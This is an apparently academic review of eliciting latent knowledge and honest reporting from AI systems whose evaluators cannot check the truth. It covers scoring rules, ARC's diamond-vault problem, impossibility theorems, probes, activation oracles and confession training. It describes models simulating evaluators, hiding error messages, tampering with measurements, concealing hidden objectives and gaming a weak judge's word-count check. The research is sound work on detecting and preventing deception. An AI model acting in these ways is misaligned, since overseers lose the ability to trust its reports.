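Many of the events people ask about happen only once. If a model gives a company a 70% chance of going bankrupt next year, a score on that single outcome can elicit the 70% but can't give the model a reason to report honestly how unsure it is of that figure. The evaluator can still ask how the probability would change with new information that both of them will see, such as the next quarterly report. One model may stay at 70% whatever the report shows, while another expects to move to 90% after a bad report or 50% after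 a good one, each equally likely. The evaluator will observe both the report and whether the company goes bankrupt, so a strictly proper score on the two together elicits the difference.

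## What an evaluator's reward elicits from an AI system

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that an evaluator approves of. The evaluator may be a person, a set of tests or another AI system. If the evaluator can establish the truth, its verdict is as good as an observed outcome, and proper scores work as usual. If it can't, the verdict is the scored outcome and the truth is a hidden fact, as with the alarm on the sealed valve.

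### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the footage. Actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, can produce footage that looks perfect.

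To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the tampering, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its computation must contain information that the footage doesn't show. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such information. Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera.

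The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example because a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. They hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. An honest reporter (ARC's "direct translator") translates the predictor's representation of the situation into terms people use. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the reporter looks up where the diamond is. An evaluation simulator (ARC's "human simulator") uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. When a thief has taken the diamond and doctored the footage, the honest reporter answers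 "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

If people label every training case correctly, the honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and has a lower loss than the honest reporter.

### A verdict on code

Suppose a model believes that a program is correct with probability 0.2. The evaluator is an engineer who reads the code and runs a few tests. She passes 95% of correct programs and 70% of faulty ones. The model therefore expects the verdict "correct" with probability

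$$0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.70=0.75.$$

If the developer asks for the probability that the program is correct and scores the report $r$ against the verdict $y$ with $1-(r-y)^2$, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.75. That report has an expected score of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the honest report of 0.2.

A reward of 1 for a one-word answer that matches the verdict is even worse. The model's expected reward is 0.75 for answering "correct" and 0.25 for answering "faulty". Even a model that is certain the program is faulty assigns probability 0.70 to the engineer passing it. Answering "correct" therefore maximizes expected reward whatever the model believes about the program, so the developer learns nothing from the answer.

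A different score on the verdict may not help either, because, as Azrieli and colleagues proved, a score can elicit only what a belief implies about the scored outcome. A second model might think the same program is correct with probability 0.9 and that the engineer passes 80% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones. It also expects the verdict "correct" with probability 0.75, so every reward based on the verdict gives both models the same incentives.

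If the model accepts the engineer's true pass rates and the developer knows them, the correction for known error rates works here too. The developer rewards a report $r$ with $2wr-r^2$, where $w=1.2$ if the engineer passes the program and $w=-2.8$ if she rejects it, and the model's best report is 0.2. But the developer needs to know how often the engineer passes faulty code, which is hardest to find out for code the engineer can't judge. If the developer assumed that the engineer passes only 40% of faulty programs, the model's best report would be 0.64.

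As with the false alarms in hot rooms, a correction based on an accurate average gives less protection the better the model can predict which bugs the engineer misses. Suppose she passes 98% of programs with a subtle bug, but still 70% of faulty programs overall. If the model is certain that a program has a subtle bug, its expected value of $w$ is $0.98\times1.2-0.02\times2.8=1.12$. The report between 0 and 1 with the highest expected corrected reward is then 1, which means the model is claiming to be certain that the program is correct.

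### Definitions of honesty and of a training strategy

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize ARC's informal problem and prove theorems about it. They describe the model's environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are chance events, some are the model's decisions, and one is the reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the model sees that variable before it decides.

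The running example is a model that answers questions about the weather. The model and its developers both have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but neither has data on whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can make an informed guess about it. The developers can't check that guess directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

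A training strategy, in their definition, has three parts:

- a reward that depends only on variables the developers observe
- a procedure that selects situations from those available for training and records what the model does and what reward it gets
- an algorithm that takes the initial model and these data and returns a trained model.

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it names the value that the model considers most probable given what it sees. The model that gives the program a 0.2 probability of being correct is honest if it says "faulty", even if the program turns out to work. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy. If the linesmen mislead him, his wrong call is still honest. Under this definition, an honest model doesn't have to report a probability, so models that are 51% and 99% sure of an answer are equally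 honest when they give it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Friedl and colleagues represent a model's beliefs as its own causal diagram of the environment, which may differ from the true one. They build on a 2024 theorem by their co-authors Richens and Everitt, which shows that a model that behaves almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal account of it. Friedl and colleagues call a model robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every such change. They deduce that when a robustly capable model's observations determine the answer to a question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty.

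### Evaluators who make mistakes during training

When the truth is hidden, the evaluator can only reward answers that match its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if, in some training situation, the most likely verdict given the model's observations differs from the most likely truth. The engineer's errors are learnable because the most likely verdict on the program is "correct" and the most likely truth is "faulty".

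They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A capable model gives the answer with the highest expected reward, which is the evaluator's most likely verdict. When that verdict is mistaken, the model considers a different answer more likely to be true, because its beliefs about the environment are accurate.

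Random errors needn't have this effect. If the engineer always recognised faulty code but accidentally recorded the opposite verdict 10% of the time, the model's probability for the verdict "correct" would be $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$, so answering "faulty" would still have the highest expected reward.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the answer names one value.
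- The developers and the model think in terms of the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them. ARC considers a mismatch between a model's concepts and people's concepts a central part of the problem, and Friedl and colleagues set it aside.
- The model makes no mistakes about what it observes.
- The evaluator has an accurate model of the world and gives its best guess from what it sees. The paper admits that this is too optimistic.
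- The model gives one answer for one reward, and the best way of answering changes when circumstances change.
- The answer doesn't influence anything else that the reward depends on. This excludes a model that persuades the evaluator with a plausible explanation.
- The model is robustly capable. Accurate beliefs require good performance under far more changes than a training set usually contains, so a weaker model might not learn the evaluator's mistakes and might answer honestly.

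Even then, the theorem holds for almost all environments and allows for exceptional ones.

This result follows the logic of scoring rules, because the reward depends on the truth only through the verdict. But it concerns one particular reward, and a developer who knows the engineer's pass rates can instead give a reward of $w$ for the answer "correct" and $1-w$ for "faulty". The model's expected reward is then 0.2 for "correct" and 0.8 for "faulty", so it does best by answering honestly.

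### Evaluators who make mistakes only outside training

The paper's impossibility theorem covers a more favourable case, in which the evaluator is always right during training. It keeps the assumptions about questions, shared variables, accurate observation and the evaluator's best guess, and adds three more:

- In every training situation, the evaluator's most likely verdict is also the most likely truth.
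- In at least one situation outside training, the two differ.
- The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable models. As far as the developers know, it could return any model that behaves optimally in the training situations.

Under these assumptions, the strategy may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares a reward for telling the truth with a reward for matching the evaluator. Both rewards favour the same behaviour in every training situation, so a model that always tries to match the evaluator is optimal in training under either reward, and an indifferent strategy could return it. Outside training, when the evaluator is wrong, that model gives the same wrong answer.

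Suppose the training set contains only short programs, which the engineer always judges correctly. An honest model and a simulator both get full marks on all of them. After training, a user asks about a long program. Both models assign probability 0.2 to the program being correct, but the engineer would probably pass it. The honest model outputs "faulty" and the simulator outputs "correct".

The theorem is about generalisation and isn't an instance of the scoring limit. On the training questions, the verdicts reveal the truth, so a proper score elicits the model's beliefs. The problem arises when a user asks a question and nobody scores the answer. Friedl and colleagues make a similar distinction in an appendix. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies incentives, takes an agent's goals as given and rewards it for its report. A training strategy is supposed to shape the model's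 goals so that it keeps answering honestly when no reward follows.

| | Scoring limit | Impossibility theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts on the scored questions | Don't determine the hidden fact | Always match the truth |
| Best-paid answer on those questions | Can be the same for models with different beliefs | The honest answer |
| Where the dishonest answers appear | On the scored questions | On questions outside training |
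| What would help | Agreed error rates or random checks | Training on harder questions, or reasons to expect honest generalisation |

Random checks can help in both cases. If the developer fully verifies a few long programs and includes them in the training set, the reward on those programs depends on the truth, so a model that copies the engineer loses reward during training. The theorem applies to any kind of question that the improved evaluator still gets wrong.

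The proof depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Once the developers can't exclude any capable model, they can't exclude the simulator, which is one of them. The result is useful because it shows that perfect feedback during training isn't enough to exclude the simulator. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator, so "may" could mean one training run in two or one in a billion.

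The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. This doesn't follow from the theorem unless we assume indifference. Otherwise, a learning algorithm could use only the model's behaviour and still reliably settle on honest models because of the network's architecture or the order in which it learns things. Nobody has shown that current algorithms do this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

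### A correction about the mode

The honest answer in this framework is the mode of the model's belief, its most probable value. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues write that Heinrich "has shown that no such rule exists", meaning that no score elicits the mode. As an earlier section explained, Heinrich's proof covers only continuous quantities, and simple scores do elicit the mode when the list of possible answers is finite.

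Their own framework defines its diagrams only for discrete variables. In the same appendix, they propose a reward that is lower for a false answer than for a true one, and they write that this will encourage honesty. It will, as long as the developer can find out which answer is true. The remark about Heinrich doesn't affect the theorems, which concern evaluators who can't always tell whether an answer is right.

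### Evaluators who see part of what a system did

AI agents also get rewards for actions, such as installing software or searching the web, and their evaluators often see only some of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce behaviour that people prefer. In their model, the evaluator compares records of what the agent did, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard training treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything.

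In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 1 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1. When the record shows no errors, the evaluator believes there is a 0.8 probability that the installation succeeded, so she values the record at $0.8\times1-0.2\times1=0.6$. After a failure, the assistant gets 0.6 for hiding the error and 0 for showing it, although hiding it is worse for the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant gains by making the evaluator overestimate how well things went.

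The assistant can also make the user worse off by trying to look good. A success with an ordinary clean record is worth 1 to the user, but the evaluator values it at only 0.6. Suppose the assistant adds a long log that proves the installation worked, and reading it lowers the value to the user by 0.2. The result is now worth 0.8 and the evaluator values it at 0.8, so the assistant gets a higher reward for a worse result. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that, when the record is a fixed function of what happened, any behaviour that is optimal for this training but not for the user involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

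The mismatch disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant behaves. Suppose half of all installations fail. If she knows that the assistant hides every error, she learns nothing from a clean record and values it at $0.5-0.5=0$. If she knows that it shows every error, she values its work at 0.5 on average, so the assistant earns more by showing errors than by hiding them. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

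Developers could instead account for what the evaluator can't see. But even if they know exactly how she forms her beliefs, her preferences may not be enough to show what she wants. Her value of 0.6 for a clean record fits a value of 1 for success and −1 for a hidden failure, but it also fits 0.5 for success and 1 for a hidden failure. Two sets of values with the same average under each of her possible beliefs lead to the same choices, much as two beliefs that imply the same outcome distribution earn the same expected scores. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad behaviour, though it vanishes in some environments. In the example, comparisons that include the long log would help by revealing the value of a proven success. If the developers know the cost of reading the log, they can then work out the value of a hidden failure.

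Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, respond to this problem by adding a monitor that reads the agent's whole record, including what the evaluator doesn't see. The monitor reports any deception it finds, and a verifier scores the report. The monitor gets $c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report that nothing is wrong, and $-c$ for any other report. The agent's reward falls by a multiple of the monitor's score.

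Li and colleagues assume that at least one policy that is truly best for the user involves no deception, and that the penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what it gains from the evaluator's limited view. They prove that if the verifier makes no mistakes, the monitor reports accurately and the agent doesn't deceive in any equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its behaviour. The result still holds with verifier errors if they always shift the expected score by less than $c/2$ and the penalties remain large enough. The limit is $c/2$ because an accurate report that nothing is wrong scores $c$ more than a false accusation, and two errors of $c/2$ in opposite directions could close that gap.

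The monitor can only expose deception that appears in the record. For example, it could point out that an agent hid an error message. But if a model reports that a program is correct while believing otherwise, its record may contain no sign of that belief.

### Models that don't maximize their reward

These incentive results all describe the behaviour that earns the most reward. A training algorithm adjusts a model in small steps and may never reach that behaviour, and a model with other goals may not seek the reward at all. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves a guarantee of honest reporting for one family of proper scores and states that it applies to a system that maximizes its expected score. The guarantee can fail if the system has other incentives.

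*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how far the answer with the highest expected reward predicts the result of training. In its experiment, models had to say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. A model that said "buggy" also had to supply an input on which the function fails, and it received $r$ if a checker confirmed the failure. A model that said "correct" received $b$ without any check. On a buggy function, the false answer therefore always earns $b$, while the honest one earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the model's chance of finding a valid input. The incentive argument predicts that models stay honest if $pr/b$ is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". In all seven set-ups, honesty did not collapse in any run whose ratio, measured before training,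 was above 1.

Runs with a ratio just below 1 show that the incentives at the start don't determine how honest a model ends up. On one type of logic puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov set the ratio to 0.95 and compared the checker with a lottery, which rewarded honest answers at random with the same average at the start. With the checker, all four runs became less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. With the lottery, honesty collapsed in all four. Unlike the lottery, the checker rewards a model for getting better at proving its answers, and the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, enough to make honesty the better-rewarded option.

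This only mildly corrects the incentive argument, because the comparison still works with the model's current abilities in place of its initial ones. Other runs depart more clearly from that argument. With a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the two code models recognised as correct fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52% after 100 steps. A reward-maximizing model would never call a program buggy if it knew the program was correct, because no input can reveal a bug that isn't there. The models called correct programs buggy because training on buggy programs also changed their answers about correct ones.

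Bottman and Oblomkov capture this in an approximate condition for a single training step. The step makes the model more honest about buggy programs if

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate on the programs for which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ is the pull from correct programs, on which "correct" is the right thing to say. This pull starts out strong and fades as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs. It explains why runs with a ratio of 1.25 on code fell almost to zero honesty before they began to recover.

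A model that fails to maximize reward can therefore be either more or less honest than its incentives suggest. Developers can still use incentive theory to work out which answers the reward favors, and in these experiments that incentive was strong enough to determine the outcome of most runs.

### Whether training favours honest answers

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would be honest. The predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. A simulator also needs a model of how people draw conclusions from footage.

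They want a strategy that works in the worst case, so they don't rely on this argument. Their method is a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a plausible world where it fails. A single such world is enough to reject the strategy. They consider ways to favour honest reporters over others that fit the data equally well, but conclude that the methods they tried aren't enough. Someone who only wants honesty to be likely could accept a strategy that they reject, and the impossibility theorem doesn't settle that disagreement because it gives no probabilities.

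Systematic errors in the training data weaken the optimistic argument. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training questions in a predictable way, a simulator earns reward on those 50 that an honest model loses. Any natural tendency towards honesty has to outweigh that difference, as well as the difficulty of translating between the model's concepts and people's, which could be large if the two don't correspond neatly.

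Some methods from 2026 try to make a model that simulates its reviewer fail during training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) aims to train an honest persona that reveals what a model knows. The paper warns that if a reviewer who saw only the model's output could have produced the training data, the model will most easily learn to simulate that reviewer. An outside model therefore writes the data after seeing a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and being told which response came from which. A persona that imitates a reviewer without this information can't match the labels. It could still learn to imitate a reviewer who knows the instructions, which would be harmless for questions about bias in the instructions but not for questions about facts that this reviewer doesn't know.

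*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with evaluators of varying reliability and telling it how reliable each one is. In deployment, the developers ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would reward. They hope the model will extend the pattern from weak and moderate evaluators to an ideal one. Training includes no verdicts from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the kind of generalisation that the impossibility theorem leaves uncertain.

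### Looking inside the model

In the impossibility theorem, a model is a rule that assigns behaviour to situations, and its training data consist of what the developers observe of that behaviour and its surroundings. Developers who can also read a model's internal computation might be able to tell an honest model from a simulator even when both give the same answers. Their training strategy would no longer be indifferent between the two, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

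Bottman and Oblomkov found some evidence that the necessary information can survive dishonest training. Before that training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier of the network's internal activity, to distinguish logic puzzles in which a statement follows from the given facts and rules from those in which it doesn't. They then applied it to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given a random puzzle of each type, the probe's scores still showed which was which with a probability between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. But with its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable statements as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. A developer who didn't adjust the cutoff would have missed most of the bluffing.

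They could fit the probe because they knew the right answer to every puzzle. In ARC's vault, people know the answers only in easy cases. A probe fitted to those cases has the same ambiguity as the reporter, because it might pick up what a person would conclude from the footage instead of what the predictor has computed. A 2022 method finds truth-related directions in a network's activity without labels. This avoids copying errors in human labels, but doesn't by itself show that the directions represent the model's beliefs.

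Azrieli and colleagues assume that the scored outcome depends on the hidden fact and not on the forecaster's belief about it. A reading of a model's internal state can depend on the belief itself. The two models that gave a program probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 expected the same verdict from the engineer, but their internal states might differ. A developer could then reward each model for an answer that agrees with its own state. But once the reward depends on the reading, training can raise the reward by changing the internal state as well as the answer.

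## Experiments on AI answers that evaluators cannot check

Friedl and colleagues proved that perfect feedback during training doesn't rule out an evaluation simulator, but their theorem doesn't show how likely one is. To find out what happens in practice, researchers train models on questions they can check, then ask about things the training signal never covered. To mark these answers, they use facts they already know but kept out of training.

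These experiments try to overcome the scoring limit in two ways. Some give the evaluator an extra observation, such as the model's internal activity or evidence the model supplies. Others add no observation and rely on training to favour honest answers.

### What a reading of the internal state adds

In the previous section, one model assigned probability 0.2 to a program being correct and another assigned 0.9, but both assigned probability 0.75 to the engineer passing it. Suppose the developer can also read each model's internal activity, and in 90% of cases the reading shows the answer that the model considers more likely. The developer asks for a one-word answer, "correct" or "faulty", and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reading. The first model's expected reward is 0.9 for "faulty" and 0.1 for "correct", and the second model's is the reverse. Each model therefore maximizes its expected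 reward by giving the answer it considers more likely.

However, the developer has to know what the reading measures. Suppose it agrees with the truth on 90% of short programs, which the engineer always judges correctly. It may reflect either the model's belief about the program or the verdict the model expects from the engineer, because the two are the same on short programs. To find out which, the developer needs faulty programs that the engineer passed. Suppose a full verification finds 20, and the model recognises all of them as faulty. If the reading is still 90% accurate, it will show "faulty" for about 18 if it measures the model's belief, and for about 2 if it measures the expected verdict. Twenty cases are enough, but someone has to establish the truth about them by other means, and the result covers only programs of that kind.

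### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this type in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models in total. The training answers were correct when a question mentioned Alice and followed a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, a sum counted as true for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

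The researchers then fitted linear probes to the models' internal activity, using correct labels for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the models gave wrong answers. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best probing method reached 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes fitted to Bob's wrong answers and 0.87 for probes fitted to correct answers on Alice's hard questions. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two scores.

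Alice's labels don't determine whether a probe learns the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same on her questions. On Bob's questions, probes in the middle layers of the networks mostly still followed the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's false answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend probing the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. A developer can apply this rule without knowing the answers to Bob's questions, but the researchers needed those answers to confirm that it works.

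They also fitted a detector of unusual internal activity, using only Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide which answers to verify.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) revises the earlier conclusion that a probe for truth carries over to new contexts. It tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. Probes transferred well between most of these domains but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on one other kind of lie. A probe trained on all the domains together did well. These models therefore contain a general signal for truth, but a developer may need labelled examples of the relevant kind of lie to find it.

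### What is true and what sounds true

In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers train on simple questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to the harder questions of interest, for which they use no labels. Other methods use no labels at all and look for a consistent set of answers, for instance one that never calls both a statement and its negation true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches with prompts and probes on the open-weight Llama 3.1 models. They used the correct answers only for marking and for computing upper limits on performance.

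Most methods did much worse when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. The researchers took school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. With politicians' statements, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the claims were factually correct.

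The methods also didn't reveal when a question had no answer. On a mixture of mathematics and normative political claims, their confidence was about as high for the politics as for the mathematics. Results were more mixed for detecting malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method that did well was a probe trained on an easy labelled task. It did well on the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.87, but poorly on the smaller one, with an AUROC of 0.67.

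Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed because developers use these methods where no answer key exists. A method that has learned to detect political leaning may therefore look as if it works. The experiments didn't include fine-tuning or reward-based training, so the results concern what simple tools extract from a model, not how rewards change it.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests more directly whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompt gave models labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. A model that judges claims by plausibility gets these wrong. As pre-training continued, the models switched back and forth between following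 truth and following plausibility, rather than improving steadily. They learned from examples in a prompt and received no reward, but the result is evidence against a simple version of the hope that more capable models naturally learn to report the truth.

### Corrupted measurements

In ARC's vault story, the footage may be false and the evaluator may not know it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the story into a test with short Python programs. A program starts with a diamond in a vault, and then a robber and a protector act on the vault. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and an object whose printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has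 altered the vault so that the other two readings stay positive.

These measurements are the training signal. On a trusted set of 5,000 simple programs, all three are always right. On an untrusted set of 20,000 programs, 40% have a diamond and three positive measurements, while 10% have three positive measurements and no diamond. The researchers withheld the truth about the untrusted programs and measured how often a method scored a real success higher than a faked one.

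One method uses failed tampering. If one reading is positive and another is negative, something has probably interfered with them. A probe learns to recognise the model's internal activity during such disagreements, and the developer hopes it will also detect tampering that succeeds completely. This requires an extra observation and the assumption that failed and successful tampering produce similar activity inside the model.

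Several methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the truth. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote stories about AI systems that had to reach a profit target and sometimes deceived the auditor. The same method did best there but was far from perfect. In the most realistic test, the task was to tell whether a function was correct or merely passed its listed test cases, and no method significantly closed the gap between the baselines and a probe trained on the truth.

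The benchmark is now dated. The researchers used models with at most 7 billion parameters and wrote the tampering themselves instead of letting a model learn it during training. In later experiments on self-reports, a model did learn to fool its judge during training.

### Asking one model about another's internal activity

A probe answers only one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. Each of these oracles starts as a copy of the model it examines. It receives the recorded activity in place of some words of its prompt, together with a question such as "Is this statement true?"

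The researchers trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the instructions the examined model had received, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded activity. None used activity from a model with a planted secret.

They tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), many of the same researchers added models that act on what they know about the user's gender or on coded instructions but deny it when asked. The oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internal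 activity. It discovered the coded instructions in 59% of cases, against 52%.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could report facts that weren't in the text. They trained models on the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name. For the three open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The open models gave the right details more than 80% of the time when asked directly in open-ended questions, so the oracle missed most of what they could state. Its training didn't include expressing uncertainty, so its frequent wrong guesses came without warning.

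*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem with the evidence. An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the internal activity and answer from that text alone. In the vault, such an oracle would reconstruct the doctored footage and report that the diamond is safe, making it an evaluation simulator that takes internal activity as its input. Tests like the one with invented people can detect this, because the text contains only a name. The paper improves the training data and gives the oracle activity from more layers and positions, but describes these changes as a partial remedy.

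### Rewards checked against known answers

Developers can also train a model to report on itself. If they know the right answer to each training question, they can reward the model for giving it or for admitting ignorance, as in the earlier scheme of answering or abstaining. In *TruthRL* (2025), the result depended heavily on the verifier that marked the answers. With a language model as the verifier, the trained model had a truthfulness score of 37.2 and a false-answer rate of 19.4%. With a simple rule-based verifier, it abstained on the vast majority of questions, which reduced the false-answer rate to 3.6% but also lowered the truthfulness score to −3.6.

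The scoring argument suggests why. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, but the verifier accepts only 60% of right answers because it can't handle different wordings. The chance of acceptance is 0.48. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one loses 1, answering earns −0.04 on average, so abstaining is better. The abstention then reflects the model's estimate of the verifier's reliability as well as its confidence in the answer.

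*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) collects more than 560,000 questions for training models to state their confidence. For each question, a model gives one main answer and 20 sampled ones, and the researchers record whether the answers are consistent and whether they are correct. Developers can measure consistency without an answer key, but a model may repeat the same mistake 20 times, so only the correctness score links confidence to accuracy. The benchmark also includes about 33,000 test questions from data sets not used in training. These test whether honest confidence carries over to new questions, but only to those with recorded answers.

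Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a more ambitious kind of transfer. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school question, correctly half the time, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. The training was supervised and used no reward, and the researchers knew whether each answer was correct.

They then gave the model long tasks whose instructions included a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep the objective secret. The untrained model always denied having one, while the trained model almost always admitted it and rarely made a false admission. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training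 never mentioned hidden objectives, so the result depends on the model extending its honesty about mistakes to its aims.

Another experiment shows that the effect of this training depends on what the model believes. Li, Phuong and Tan chose very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to admit that these answers were wrong, its honesty on other tasks mostly disappeared. When they trained it to say that they were right, as it apparently believed, much of that honesty returned. An answer key can therefore teach a model to say things it doesn't believe. To train honesty directly, developers would need labels for the model's beliefs, which can differ from the truth on hard questions.

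The training also reduced how often the model obeyed its system instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%, so some of the confessions may instead come from weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet.

### Rewards based on a judge's opinion

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that works without an answer key. A version of GPT-5 Thinking writes its main answer, then a confession that lists its instructions and assesses whether it followed each one. Another model judges the confession for accuracy and completeness. This judgement affects only the reward for the confession, so admitting that it cheated does not lower the model's reward for the main answer.

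Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all answers, the share of violations it concealed is higher. For example, a model that broke instructions in half of the tests would have concealed about 9% of its violations.

In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's actual length. The weak judge scored the main answers higher as their actual quality fell. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

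Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the difficulty of lying successfully. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and $d$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. If the model is rewarded only when the judge accepts its report, confessing has the higher expected reward when $c>d$. A model that cheated on a word count can point to the sentence where it did so, and a judge that would have missed the problem can easily confirm it. The confession thus gives the judge an additional observation, as did the failing inputs that Bottman and Oblomkov's models supplied.

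The argument weakens when the model can't produce convincing evidence. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle corruption of the tests only once in 1,000 cases but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it in 5% of cases. Then $c=0.95$ and $d=0.999$, so denial earns a slightly higher expected reward. A bonus of about 6% for admitting a serious fault would reverse this. If the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the reward for an accepted confession would have to be about five times the reward for an accepted denial. With a reward that large, the model would also gain by inventing a fault if the judge believed invented faults more than 20% of the time.

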